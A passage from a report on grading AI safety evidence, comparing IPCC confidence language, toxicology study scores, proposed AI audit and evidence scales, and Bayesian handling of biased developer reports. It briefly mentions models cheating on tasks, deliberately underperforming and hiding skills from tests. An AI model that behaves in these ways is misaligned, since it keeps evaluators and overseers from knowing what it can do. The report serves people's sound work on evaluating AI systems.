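The two judgements give nine combinations, from which the authors derive a confidence level of "very low", "low", "medium", "high" or "very high". No formula determines the level. More evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence, but two teams could assign different levels to the same combination. The authors must therefore write a "traceable account" of how they assessed the evidence and agreement behind the finding.

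Under this method, if evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two facts and assign no confidence level. If evidence is robust or agreement is high, but not both, they assign a level when they can. They should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are presenting them. Confidence is not a probability, and authors should normally state a probability only when their confidence is at least high.

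Evaluators could adopt most of this unchanged. A traceable account would give the evidence and reasoning that are missing from verdicts such as "low risk" in system cards. Letting companies withhold a level would also help, because they could report "limited evidence, low agreement" instead of having to choose between "low risk" and "cannot rule out".

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to match the precision of a claim to the evidence. Depending on what they know, authors might state only the direction of a change, its order of magnitude, or a range. An evaluator following this advice would not use a single number to summarise a result like METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended on how METR counted cheating.

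The advice on findings that depend on other findings is also useful. A report might conclude that a model could help a novice make a weapon if someone removed its safeguards. The evaluators may be very confident about what the model would do without safeguards but quite unsure whether anyone could remove them. Under the guidance, they would rate the two separately, so that readers would not mistake confidence in the first for confidence in the overall conclusion.

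Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. This takes almost no effort, and it would be especially valuable inside a company whose launch date depends on the group's conclusion.

Agreement is the hardest part to transfer. Climate scientists can compare many studies of the same planet, but an AI report often has only one test of one model version. A lack of disagreement isn't enough to rate agreement "high". Developers may also agree because they used the same flawed benchmark, as many did with SWE-bench Verified, or because they would all benefit from the same conclusion. A report should count only parties that could have reached a different answer and published it.

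Robust evidence about one model version will also be rare, because a newer version usually comes out before several teams have studied the old one. Evidence can accumulate for broader findings, such as that current models cheat on hard tasks or that they can complete increasingly long tasks. An evaluator might reasonably be more confident in such a finding than in any single score, and treat the finding as indirect evidence about the newest model.

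### What the IPCC did about unreviewed sources

According to Scientific American, the InterAcademy Council found that material that had not been peer reviewed was often relevant and appropriate. The council wanted the panel to evaluate such material properly and flag it in the reports rather than ban it.

The IPCC had already required authors who wanted to use an unpublished or unreviewed source to assess it critically and submit a copy, with the names of one or two people who could answer questions about it. The reference list then had to include a statement that the source was unpublished.

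In April 2011, a task group of the IPCC (2011) advised against flagging unreviewed sources. It considered the line between reviewed and unreviewed work too unclear, since some institutes review their own reports thoroughly and some journal papers are worse than those reports. It also thought that flagging thousands of titles would take a lot of work and lead to misjudgements.

The rules that the IPCC (2011) adopted the following month have no flag. All sources go into the same reference list, and authors must check the quality of every one of them, with these distinctions:

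- Peer-reviewed work has priority if it is available.
- Reports from governments, companies and research institutions are allowed, but they bring an extra responsibility to check their quality and validity.
- Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information.
- Blogs, social networking sites, broadcast media and personal communications of scientific results are not acceptable.

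The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applied its asterisks unevenly, which supports the task group's fear of misjudgements. But dropping the flag also left readers to find out for themselves which sources nobody had reviewed. An AI report usually has far fewer sources than a climate assessment, so it could describe the important ones individually.

The IPCC's ban on certain formats would be harmful in AI safety. METR, the AI Security Institute and the developers publish many of their findings as web posts, and METR's reviews rely partly on interviews with employees. A writer who followed the IPCC's rules would have to leave out some of the best outside evidence but could still use a developer's system card, which counts as an industry report. A better rule for AI would set requirements for what a source discloses, whatever its format.

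The storage rules would transfer more easily. Authors who use material that is not publicly or commercially available must submit a full copy. Reviewers can ask to see it, and the panel's secretariat keeps it after publication in case someone alleges an error. An evaluator could deposit transcripts, settings and scoring records with a trusted body in the same way. Another team could then check the scoring after access to the model had ended, even though it could not rerun the test.

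The IPCC also has a protocol for correcting published reports. It covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, and leaves new knowledge for a later assessment. This is too narrow for AI safety reports, because evaluators who relied on FrontierMath before its correction may have had no way to know about the faulty problems, and there may never be a second report on the same model. The publisher should still add a correction to the original report, and separately note any change to the model.

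### Klimisch scores in toxicology

GRADE and the IPCC's method rate bodies of evidence, while toxicologists widely use a scale that rates single studies. Klimisch, Andreae and Tillmann, of the chemical company BASF, proposed it in 1997, and European guidance on registering chemicals later adopted it.

| Score | Meaning | Typical study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable without restriction | Follows an accepted testing guideline, preferably under Good Laboratory Practice |
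| 2 | Reliable with restrictions | Departs from the guideline in some way, but is well documented and scientifically acceptable |
| 3 | Not reliable | Has an unsuitable method or unconvincing documentation |
| 4 | Not assignable | Gives too little detail to judge, as in a short abstract |

Good Laboratory Practice is a set of rules for how laboratories plan, record, monitor and archive their studies. American regulators introduced such rules in the 1970s after discovering careless and fraudulent work in safety tests. Inspectors can use the records to check whether staff did what they reported.

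Manufacturers usually pay for tests that follow Good Laboratory Practice because regulators require them. University researchers seldom follow these rules, partly because of the cost and partly because they are often trying out new methods. Industry's own tests therefore tend to get the top score on a scale that gives more credit for Good Laboratory Practice.

Myers, vom Saal and colleagues made this criticism in 2009 of how American and European regulators had assessed bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. They objected that the regulators had relied on two industry-funded studies done under Good Laboratory Practice and given too little weight to a large body of publicly funded research reporting harm. In their view, regulators should look for appropriate controls and the most sensitive methods. A laboratory that follows its plan perfectly can still miss a harm the plan was unsuited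 to detect.

Defenders of the rules rightly note that regulators can inspect the raw data from a study done under Good Laboratory Practice, which they often cannot do with a university paper. But it is a mistake to treat good records as proof that a study was well designed.

### CRED, the proposed replacement

In 2016, Moermond, Kase and colleagues proposed a more detailed method for rating studies of how chemicals affect wildlife, called CRED (Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating Ecotoxicity Data). Raters judge a study's reliability on 20 criteria and its relevance on 13, with guidance on applying them. The separate relevance rating is the important change, because a reliable study can still be unsuitable for answering a regulator's question.

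Kase, Korkaric and colleagues compared the two methods in a ring test, in which many people assess the same material and organisers compare their answers. The 75 participants, risk assessors from 12 countries, considered CRED more accurate and consistent than the Klimisch method, less dependent on expert judgement, and practical to use. These impressions support using detailed criteria, but they do not prove that the resulting scores were closer to the truth. Some of the organisers had also helped to develop CRED.

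CRED's distinction would change how a report treats Company A. Suppose the company met every STREAM criterion and an outside inspector found that its records matched its test plan. A scale like Klimisch's could give its test the top score, even though the test consisted of 30 written questions put to a model with its safeguards on. On a scale like CRED's, the test might score high on reliability but would still score low on relevance to whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

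The inspection would also miss some kinds of bias. The inspector could confirm that Company A followed its plan, but the company wrote the plan and could have chosen easy questions or weak elicitation before the first run. So an outside reviewer should examine the choice of test as well as the records.

Toxicologists use positive controls to catch insensitive tests. They give some animals a substance known to cause the harm in question, and if those animals show no effect, the test can't show that anything else is harmless. An AI developer could likewise run its test on a model deliberately trained to have the skill being tested, or to have it and hide it. If the test missed the skill, a negative result for the real model would mean little. Checking for a dangerous skill this way would need strict security, so developers might use a harmless skill of similar difficulty.

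Klimisch's top score would be hard to define for AI, because it depends on accepted testing guidelines that stay the same for years. AI developers have no comparable guidelines, and a benchmark can go from recommended to withdrawn within months, as SWE-bench Pro did. Report writers who gave extra credit for following a standard test would have to check that the test was still sound when the developer ran it.

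## Evidence scales proposed for AI systems

In 2026, AI researchers proposed at least four schemes for grading or describing evidence about AI systems. The AI Assurance Levels show how thoroughly an outside auditor has examined a company. AgentStripes grades the evidence for an AI agent's safeguards, and R-BED sets rules for when a claim about an AI system counts as supported. Evaluation Cards present the background to a benchmark score and, by design, give no grade. None of the proposals tests whether its labels lead readers to better judgements.

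### How much an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits in which outsiders use confidential information to check a company's safety claims. The level shows how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
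|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Key systems with all safeguards removed; samples of training and testing logs; unredacted safety arguments; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
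| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their inner workings; training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Deception that involves compromised monitoring tools or several colluding parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

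Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-1, they accept most of the company's formal statements, while at AAL-2 they rely mainly on direct evidence. AAL-2 auditors rerun a sample of the company's internal tests, look for models that deliberately underperform, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. With these checks, they could catch a company that had published only its most favourable results.

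AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. AAL-4 would suit cases where even a very suspicious party must be able to rely on the result, such as a US-China agreement on AI safety. Several teams would work independently, make unannounced inspections and dismantle hardware samples to look for tampering.

The scope widens at higher levels because an auditor can be right about one product and still mislead readers about the company. A company may run a riskier model internally than the one it sells, or later connect the audited model to a new tool. Its public product may be secure while the servers that store the model are easy to break into, and a thief could copy the model and run it without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors. An AAL-1 audit rules out few of them, so a report that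 cites such an audit should name the system audited and avoid conclusions about the whole company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that a leading company might be, for example, one that produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the previous year. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

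When the paper came out in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level outside assessors had reached, and some other industries would not count such limited work as an audit. AAL-3 then looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1 well, because METR had somewhat more than black-box access.

METR's later study of AI research at Anthropic is harder to assign a level. Its length and heavy use of internal evidence fit AAL-2, but it examined one question rather than the company's safety practices in general. Anthropic's redactions would not affect the level, which depends on what the auditor saw. An assessment could therefore have a high level even if readers can check very little of the public report.

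If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would remove much of the advantage of secrecy. Some of the co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already test frontier models and could expect more work if companies adopted the proposal. The paper reports no test of whether two auditors would assign the same level to the same audit.

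### From documentation to independent testing

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale for AI agents, which use tools and take actions with limited supervision. An assessor examines 40 capabilities of one released version of an agent, such as whether it stops at a set limit and whether it waits for approval before taking an action with real effects. The assessor gives each capability a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and a separate evidence level.

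| Level | Source of the evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing the assessor could use | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own test runs, after integrity checks | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published set of tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | The assessor's own tests in a closed environment | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by a third party independent of the developer and the assessor | 1.00 |

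A capability contributes (*r*/3) × *e*, where *r* is the rating and *e* is the credit. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation therefore scores 0.50, slightly more than the 0.47 for an adequate one that the assessor finds in the code. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could raise its ratings by describing safeguards that do not exist. They also report the ratings and evidence levels separately, so that readers can see what produced the combined score.

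The overall score is a weighted average out of 100, in which the most safety-critical capabilities count three times as much as minor ones. Every 12.5 points earns one stripe, up to seven. Three limits, known as gates, stop a good average from hiding a serious gap:

- An agent gets no stripes if it fails a basic requirement, such as having instructions for running it.
- It gets at most one stripe if any of its main safeguards is less than adequate.
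- It gets at most two stripes until test runs show that the safeguards work. The developer's own runs can raise this limit to four, rerunnable tests or the assessor's tests to six, and only independent tests to seven.

Tests by the assessor (E5a) and by an independent third party (E5b) earn the same credit because credit reflects how strongly someone checked the safeguard. Independence affects only the seventh stripe.

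The developer's own runs receive a high credit of 0.85, but only under strict rules. The developer must repeat every scenario at least five times, and the safeguard must work every time. The assessor checks that the logs belong to the released version and reruns a random sample where possible. Logs that fail these checks count only as documentation.

Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public agent projects. Three AI judges, all Claude models, rated each project from a selection of its files. The assessment used no evidence from running the agents, so no project could earn more than two stripes. Seventeen projects got one stripe and one got two. For the other 12, the judges had not seen a file they needed, and the researchers could give only a range.

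When a new panel of judges rated the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In a separate comparison of 22 projects, both the judges and most of the file selections changed, and only 11 levels stayed the same. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.79 in the first comparison and 0.09 in the second. Changing only the panel had made little difference, so the change of files probably caused most of the disagreement in the second comparison.

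The two panels' ratings still mostly agreed after the files changed, but the levels differed because one missing file could leave a whole gate undecided. In an AI safety report, two evaluators might likewise agree about every document they both read but give different grades because only one saw the company's incident log. A grade should therefore come with a list of the evidence the rater saw.

The credits hardly affected the levels in this trial, although they look like the most precise part of the scale. Naik and colleagues varied the credits, weights and related settings at random 2,000 times, and the final level never changed for more than one project. Lowering the standard for the main safeguards by one point changed the level for 13 projects. Naik and colleagues set both the credits and the standards by their own judgement.

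They had also revised the rules after seeing earlier results. The same ratings put no project at zero stripes under the old rules, but gave nine projects a range starting at zero under the new ones. Those ranges started at zero because evidence was missing, not because the judges had found a failure.

All five researchers work for Algen.AI, a company in Bengaluru. They describe the levels as unvalidated and advise against using them for certification, public rankings or decisions to deploy an agent. No human rated the projects, and the judges were all models from one family, so their agreement on 27 of 30 levels could partly reflect shared mistakes.

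### How many clean trials a claim needs

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, concentrates on when the evidence is enough. Every important claim about an AI system gets one of four statuses:

- **Supported (bounded):** adequate evidence supports the claim, but only for the stated versions, conditions and period.
- **Refuted:** sound evidence shows a violation.
- **Unresolved:** crucial evidence is missing, too uncertain or not independent enough.
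- **Not applicable:** a documented reason explains why the claim does not apply.

Srivastava stresses that "unresolved" does not mean safe. If a developer ran a weak test and found no dangerous ability, its claim that the model lacks that ability would be unresolved, even if the developer rated the risk "low" in its system card.

For a claim about a rate, the evaluator must fix the highest acceptable rate before the test. The calculation is the same as for Company A's 30 failed tasks, but solved for the number of trials. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below a threshold *p*, the evaluator needs *n* trials without a failure, where:

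*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A threshold ten times as strict requires about ten times as many trials. A single failure also raises the number required, from 29 trials to 46 for the 10% threshold.

Company A's 30 tasks would be just enough to support a claim that its model succeeds less than 10% of the time on similar tasks. But a 10% chance of useful help with a weapon would be far too high, and supporting a claim of less than 0.1% would require about 3,000 tasks. Few developers could write that many good tasks, and an uplift study with thousands of participants would be even harder to run.

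The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Thousands of ordinary requests without a failure would therefore give little assurance against a malicious user who keeps changing an attack until it works.

Srivastava illustrates the rule with an invented customer-service agent that must not pay refunds above a limit. Testers try 25 times to force an excessive refund and never succeed, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, above the 10% threshold, so the claim is unresolved. The company then adds a separate check on refunds. An independent reviewer tries 60 times to force an excessive refund, also without success. This lowers the bound to 6.0%, so the claim is supported for that version.

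The invented example uses two-sided 95% intervals, which leave 2.5% at each end. This is stricter than the one-sided bound behind the trial counts, including the figure of 29, which leaves all 5% at one end. With two-sided intervals, the 10% threshold needs 36 clean trials. A claim with 29 to 35 clean trials would therefore be supported under the one-sided bound but unresolved under the two-sided interval, so the evaluator should also choose the type of interval in advance.

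R-BED has a separate scale for the independence of whoever produced the evidence:

| Level | Producer of the evidence |
|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or operates the system |
| I1 | A separate team in the same reporting line |
| I2 | An independent function in the same organisation, with its own reporting line |
| I3 | An outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome |

Unlike a simple division into internal and third-party tests, the scale gives a developer credit for keeping its testers separate from its product team. However, it has no level for an outside firm that hopes for more work from the developer, because such a firm does not qualify for I3 and the other levels are for teams inside the organisation.

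Srivastava grades safeguards on another scale. A safeguard is at L0 if it merely exists, L1 if its design has been reviewed, L2 if it meets targets in realistic tests, and L3 if an I2 or I3 party has verified the results. A team that measures its own safeguard can therefore reach L2 at most.

Srivastava is an independent researcher, and nobody has tested the method in practice. Srivastava leaves seven hypotheses for future studies, including that trained reviewers would agree on a claim's status more often than chance. The AgentStripes trial suggests they might not if they saw different evidence.

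### When evidence expires

R-BED's most useful feature for a report writer may be how it handles changes to a system, which GRADE leaves largely to raters' judgement. Under R-BED, each piece of evidence has a record of the set-up that produced it, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. The record also has a review date, an optional expiry date and a list of the parts on which the evidence depends. A table shows what to do when one of those parts changes.

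| How far the evidence depends on the part | Small fix | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence that needs a retest cannot support new decisions until someone reruns the test. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to "unresolved".

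In the refund example, a major change to the model would invalidate the test of excessive refunds. A drill that measured how quickly the company detected problems would remain valid, because it did not depend on the model. If an evaluator had listed no dependencies for a piece of evidence, any change larger than a small fix would require a retest, which sensibly puts the burden of poor records on the people who keep them.

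The entries in the table are illustrative defaults that are not based on data. Srivastava also acknowledges that the rules ignore the combined effect of many small fixes, although a model that gets one every week could behave quite differently by the end of the year. Outsiders could apply the table only if the developer told them about each change.

An AgentStripes level applies to one release and lapses with the next. Evidence from test runs also lapses if an outside model service that the agent relies on changes, and an assessor must redo any assessment older than twelve months before it is reused. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They suggest a yearly or half-yearly check for slow-moving matters such as governance, a new review after a release or a serious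 incident, and automatic monitoring for everything that changes quickly.

The simplest version of these ideas would add almost no work to a safety report. Beside each main finding, the writer would list the model version, the test date and the kinds of change that would make the finding out of date.

### Showing the gaps without giving a grade

Reuel and colleagues instead display four signals on Evaluation Cards, the website that holds their collection of benchmark results. The signals describe the results and the benchmarks behind them.

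| Signal | Question for the reader | What the site shows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun this test? | A warning and a list of missing settings | Covers only a few basic settings |
| Reporting completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | A score from 0 to 1 and the number of missing fields, out of 28 | Measures the amount of documentation, not the rigour of the test |
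| Provenance | Who reported the result, and what risks come with the benchmark? | Developer or outsider, with a list of risks | Relies on reporters to describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Do different set-ups and reporters give similar scores? | A warning if scores differ by more than 5%, with the differences in settings | Ignores differences due to chance |

The site has no letter grades, pass marks or rankings. Reuel and colleagues want to make omissions visible without enforcing a standard, and they worry that developers will present thorough documentation as proof of a rigorous test. But the completeness signal is a number between 0 and 1, so many readers will probably treat it as a grade.

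The entry for GPT-5 covers 118 benchmarks. For 64 of them, the site had a description that software had generated from the benchmark's published material. Those 64 scored 93% for completeness, and the rest scored 11%. A low score may therefore mean only that the site had no such description, even if the benchmark's creators had documented the benchmark well.

The reproducibility warning does little to separate strong results from weak ones, because it applies to 202 of GPT-5's 213 results (95%). The warning is accurate, though, and it may shame some developers into publishing their settings.

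Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work in AI evaluation or policy. The policy staff wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to examine technical details. The site therefore has a summary view, which replaces the list of missing settings with a sentence saying that nobody documented how the model was prompted. This is easier to understand, but an official still has to decide how much the omission matters.

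The interviewees' comments were generally favourable, but the researchers had recruited them through their own networks and had not yet run systematic usability tests.

### One claim under four scales

Each scheme gives a different amount of attention to who produced the evidence, how they obtained it and how deeply anyone checked it.

| Scheme | Who produced it | How they obtained it | How deeply someone checked it |
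|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Only outside auditors qualify, with stricter rules on independence at higher levels | Access and methods help to define each level | The main purpose of the scale |
| AgentStripes | Affects only the seventh stripe | The main purpose of the scale | Partly, through integrity checks and reruns |
| R-BED | I0 to I3 | No general grade | L0 to L3, but only for safeguards |
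| Evaluation Cards | A label without a grade | A list of missing settings | Only a comparison with other reported scores |

Suppose Company A also sells a coding agent and claims that the agent always stops after a fixed number of steps. The company's testing team, which has its own reporting line, devises 12 situations in which the agent would otherwise run forever and tries each one five times. The agent stops in all 60 runs. The company publishes the tests and settings, but no outsider has rerun them.

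An outside auditor with no commercial stake in the result spends three weeks examining the agent. The auditor tests it for dangerous abilities but checks the step limit only by reading the relevant code to confirm that the limit is there.

| Scheme | Company A's 60 runs | The auditor's reading of the code |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | No level, because no auditor took part | AAL-1 |
| AgentStripes | E4, credit 0.95 | E2, credit 0.70 |
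| R-BED | I2; claim supported against a 10% threshold if the runs are independent | I3; claim unresolved, because the auditor measured no failure rate |
| Evaluation Cards | Reported by the developer; no settings missing; no other score to compare | No score to display |

The auditor's evidence ranks higher on the AI Assurance Levels, and the company's ranks higher on AgentStripes. Under R-BED, the auditor is more independent, but only the company has evidence that the limit works. Neither order is wrong, because the company might have chosen easy situations and the auditor might have missed a setting that switches the limit off.

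The claim's status under R-BED also depends on how the evaluator counts the company's runs. If the agent always behaves the same way in a given situation, the repeats add no evidence and only 12 trials count. The one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is then about 22% instead of 5%, and the claim is unresolved. Repeats that satisfy the AgentStripes rules may therefore add little evidence under R-BED.

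A report writer with both inputs could state that an auditor found the limit in the code, that it worked in all the developer's tests, and that no outsider had tested it. The writer could also ask the auditor to rerun the published tests and add some new situations, which would probably take far less time than the rest of the audit.

None of the four schemes has a separate grade for relevance like the one toxicologists have in CRED. Company A could earn E4 for its step limit, and a reader might take that grade as evidence that the agent is safe, although an agent can do a lot of damage before reaching its limit. Srivastava wants someone to review whether a test measures the claim before anyone relies on it, but that review has no level of its own. A writer using any of these scales would have to explain in words how closely the test matched the risk.

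## Combining inputs of unequal credibility

After grading each input, a report writer still has to draw one conclusion from all of them. Probability theory can help by showing how far each input should move a reader's opinion and where common shortcuts fail. Most of the figures involved are guesses, so the theory is better for comparing pieces of evidence than for calculating a final percentage.

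### A source that might call any model safe

The basic measure of a piece of evidence's strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. If a reader starts with even odds that a model is safe and then sees evidence with a ratio of 9, the odds become 9:1, or a 90% chance.

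In *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) applied this kind of reasoning to test results from instruments that may not work. They treated an unreliable instrument as one that gives random results. A developer selling an AI model is more likely to err in one direction, so the Bayesian model needs a small change to cover developers' reports.

Suppose that Company A reports what its test showed with probability *r*, and otherwise reports "safe" regardless of the result. The test gives a result of "safe" with probability *a* if the model is safe and *b* if it is not. The likelihood ratio of a "safe" report is then:

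(*ra* + 1 − *r*) / (*rb* + 1 − *r*)

The term 1 − *r* appears in both the numerator and the denominator because a company that ignores its results would report "safe" in either case. The larger this term is, the closer the ratio gets to 1, at which point readers learn nothing from the report. The table uses a good test, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1.

| *r* | Likelihood ratio of a "safe" report | Chance that the model is safe, from even odds | Highest ratio possible with a perfect test |
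|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | No limit |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 83% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |

A 10% chance that the company ignores its results cuts the value of the report almost in half. The last column comes from setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 0, which gives 1 / (1 − *r*). If readers think there is a 50% chance that Company A would report "safe" whatever it found, no improvement to the test can raise the ratio above 2.

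Trust has little effect if the test is poor. If an unsafe model would pass Company A's 30 written questions 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.4 at *r* = 0.9 and only 1.5 at *r* = 1. A report writer should ask for a better test here. If the test is good, an outside check of the company's records would help more.

*r* can be low even if nobody lied. The company might rerun the test until it gets a clean result, or its managers might dismiss every worrying score as a grading error. Either way, the company would make the same public statement whatever the model could do.

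An "unsafe" report from the same company is much more informative. Under these assumptions, only a company that reports its real results would make one, so *r* cancels out. Even at *r* = 0.5, the report is nine times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe. This holds only if the source has nothing to gain from bad news. A rival, or a firm that sells protection against dangerous models, might report "unsafe" whatever its results, in which case only its "safe" reports would keep their full weight.

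When *r* is zero, the report should not change the reader's opinion. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) separates the truth of a claim from the credibility of the person making it, so testimony from a discredited witness has little or no effect on belief in the claim. Likewise, an unreliable assurance that a model is safe is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

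Nobody knows *r* exactly, so a writer should try a range. Values from 0.7 to 0.95 give ratios from 2.5 to 6.2 for the good test. If the conclusion changes within that range, readers need to know that it depends on how far they trust the company.

Bovens and Hartmann also considered calibration, which means checking an instrument on a case with a known answer, as toxicologists do with positive controls. If an outside reviewer gave Company A's testers a model known to be dangerous without identifying it, a report of "unsafe" would also show that the testers will report bad news. But the company loses nothing by failing the reviewer's model, so this is weaker evidence that it would report bad news about its own product just before a launch.

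### Reports that share a weakness

Squaring the ratio of 4.8 to get 23 is correct for two independent sources with *r* = 0.9, but not for two "safe" reports from Company A on separate tests. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines sources as independent when what one reports is unaffected by what the others report. Two reports from one company don't meet this condition, because a company that would ignore one bad result would probably ignore the other.

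If the company either reports both results honestly or ignores both, the combined ratio is:

(*ra*² + 1 − *r*) / (*rb*² + 1 − *r*)

This comes to about 7.6. Starting from even odds, one "safe" report raises the chance that the model is safe to 83%. A second report from Company A raises it to 88%, while one from an independent source would instead raise it to 96%.

More "safe" reports can even weaken the evidence that a model is safe. A third from Company A lowers the ratio slightly, to 7.5, and ten lower it to 4.1, which is less than the ratio for a single report. The test wrongly flags a safe model one time in ten, so an honest company with a safe model would pass ten tests in a row only 35% of the time. A perfect record therefore starts to suggest that the company isn't reporting its actual results. A test that never gave false alarms would avoid this problem, but few AI evaluations are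 that good.

The same arithmetic applies to a shared benchmark. If two honest laboratories use a benchmark that has a one-in-ten chance of being so faulty that every model passes, their two "safe" results together are also worth 7.6, not 23. A writer should therefore check for shared questions, graders, software and data as well as shared ownership. For example, METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol drew on OpenAI benchmark scores.

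Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give a general rule for the value of extra evidence. If *C* is the claim, *E*₁ the evidence already in hand and *E*₂ the new evidence, then:

P(*C* | *E*₂ and *E*₁) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises the probability of the claim. It is largest when the new evidence would be surprising given the old evidence alone but expected if the claim were also true. After a model fails 30 virology questions, it would not be surprising if it failed 30 more of the same kind. It would be more informative to learn that novices with the model's help had done no better in a laboratory than novices without it, because a model could fail written questions and still be a useful assistant.

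However, reports from different sources are not always stronger evidence than repeated reports from one source. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) examined the common view that results from several independent instruments confirm a claim more than results from one, a view Bovens and Hartmann became known for criticising. The view can fail when a source may be reporting at random. Suppose there is an even chance that a source is honest, and a dishonest one reports "safe" at random one time in ten. Two "safe" reports from a single source then have a likelihood ratio of 41, compared with 25 for two separate sources. The repeated report is strong evidence that the source is honest, since a random one would rarely report "safe" twice.

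Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as random and showed that the common view holds if they are treated differently. He also objected that Bovens and Hartmann had compared only complete independence with complete dependence. An AI developer's errors are likely to favour its product, so a second source is usually worth more than a second report from the same source. Most sources in a safety report are also partly dependent, so the true value of two reports often lies between 7.6 and 23.

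### Quality scores and corrections for bias

A simpler way to combine unequal inputs is to score each one for quality and take a weighted average. For example, Company A's own uplift study might find that its model raises novices' success rate by 4 percentage points, while an outside study finds 12. If the outside study gets three times the weight, the average is 10.

A low weight reduces the effect of a bias but doesn't remove it. If Company A's study came out low because the company elicited the model poorly, the true figure could be 12 or more, and any weight on the study pulls the average down. Three more company studies with the same fault and the same result would lower the average to 7.4 without adding any new information about the model.

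The scores are also arbitrary. Jüni and colleagues (1999), in *The hazards of scoring the quality of clinical trials for meta-analysis*, applied 25 quality scales to the same 17 trials of two treatments to prevent blood clots after surgery. On six scales, the low-quality trials favoured the newer treatment and the high-quality ones showed no clear advantage. Seven scales showed the opposite pattern. On the other 12, trial quality made little difference. A reviewer could have changed the conclusion by choosing a different scale.

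Results from clinical trials suggest looking at a study's particular faults instead of its total quality score. Trials tended to exaggerate the benefit of a treatment when the people assessing the outcome knew who had received it, but the total scores did not predict the size of the effect. So in an AI evaluation, full marks for documentation should not make up for weak elicitation.

Turner and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, asked assessors to estimate how far each study's faults had probably shifted its result, and how unsure they were about the shift. The team then used these estimates to correct each result and widen its margin of error before combining the results. They treated faults in how a study was done separately from differences between the study and the question at hand, much as CRED separates reliability from relevance.

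To apply this to the two uplift studies, suppose reviewers judge that poor elicitation lowered Company A's result by about 6 ± 5 points. They also think the outside study's participants differed from the people of concern, which could have shifted its result by about ±3 points. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's study | 4 ± 3 points | 10 ± 5.8 points |
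| Outside study | 12 ± 4 points | 12 ± 5 points |
| Combined estimate | 6.9 ± 2.4 points | 11.2 ± 3.8 points |
| Weight of Company A's study | 64% | 42% |

Company A's study has the smaller standard error, perhaps because the company could afford more participants, so it gets most of the weight before the correction. The correction reduces its weight and changes its result, which raises the combined estimate from below 10 points to above 10. That change would matter if the company had promised extra safeguards for any model that raised success by 10 points or more.

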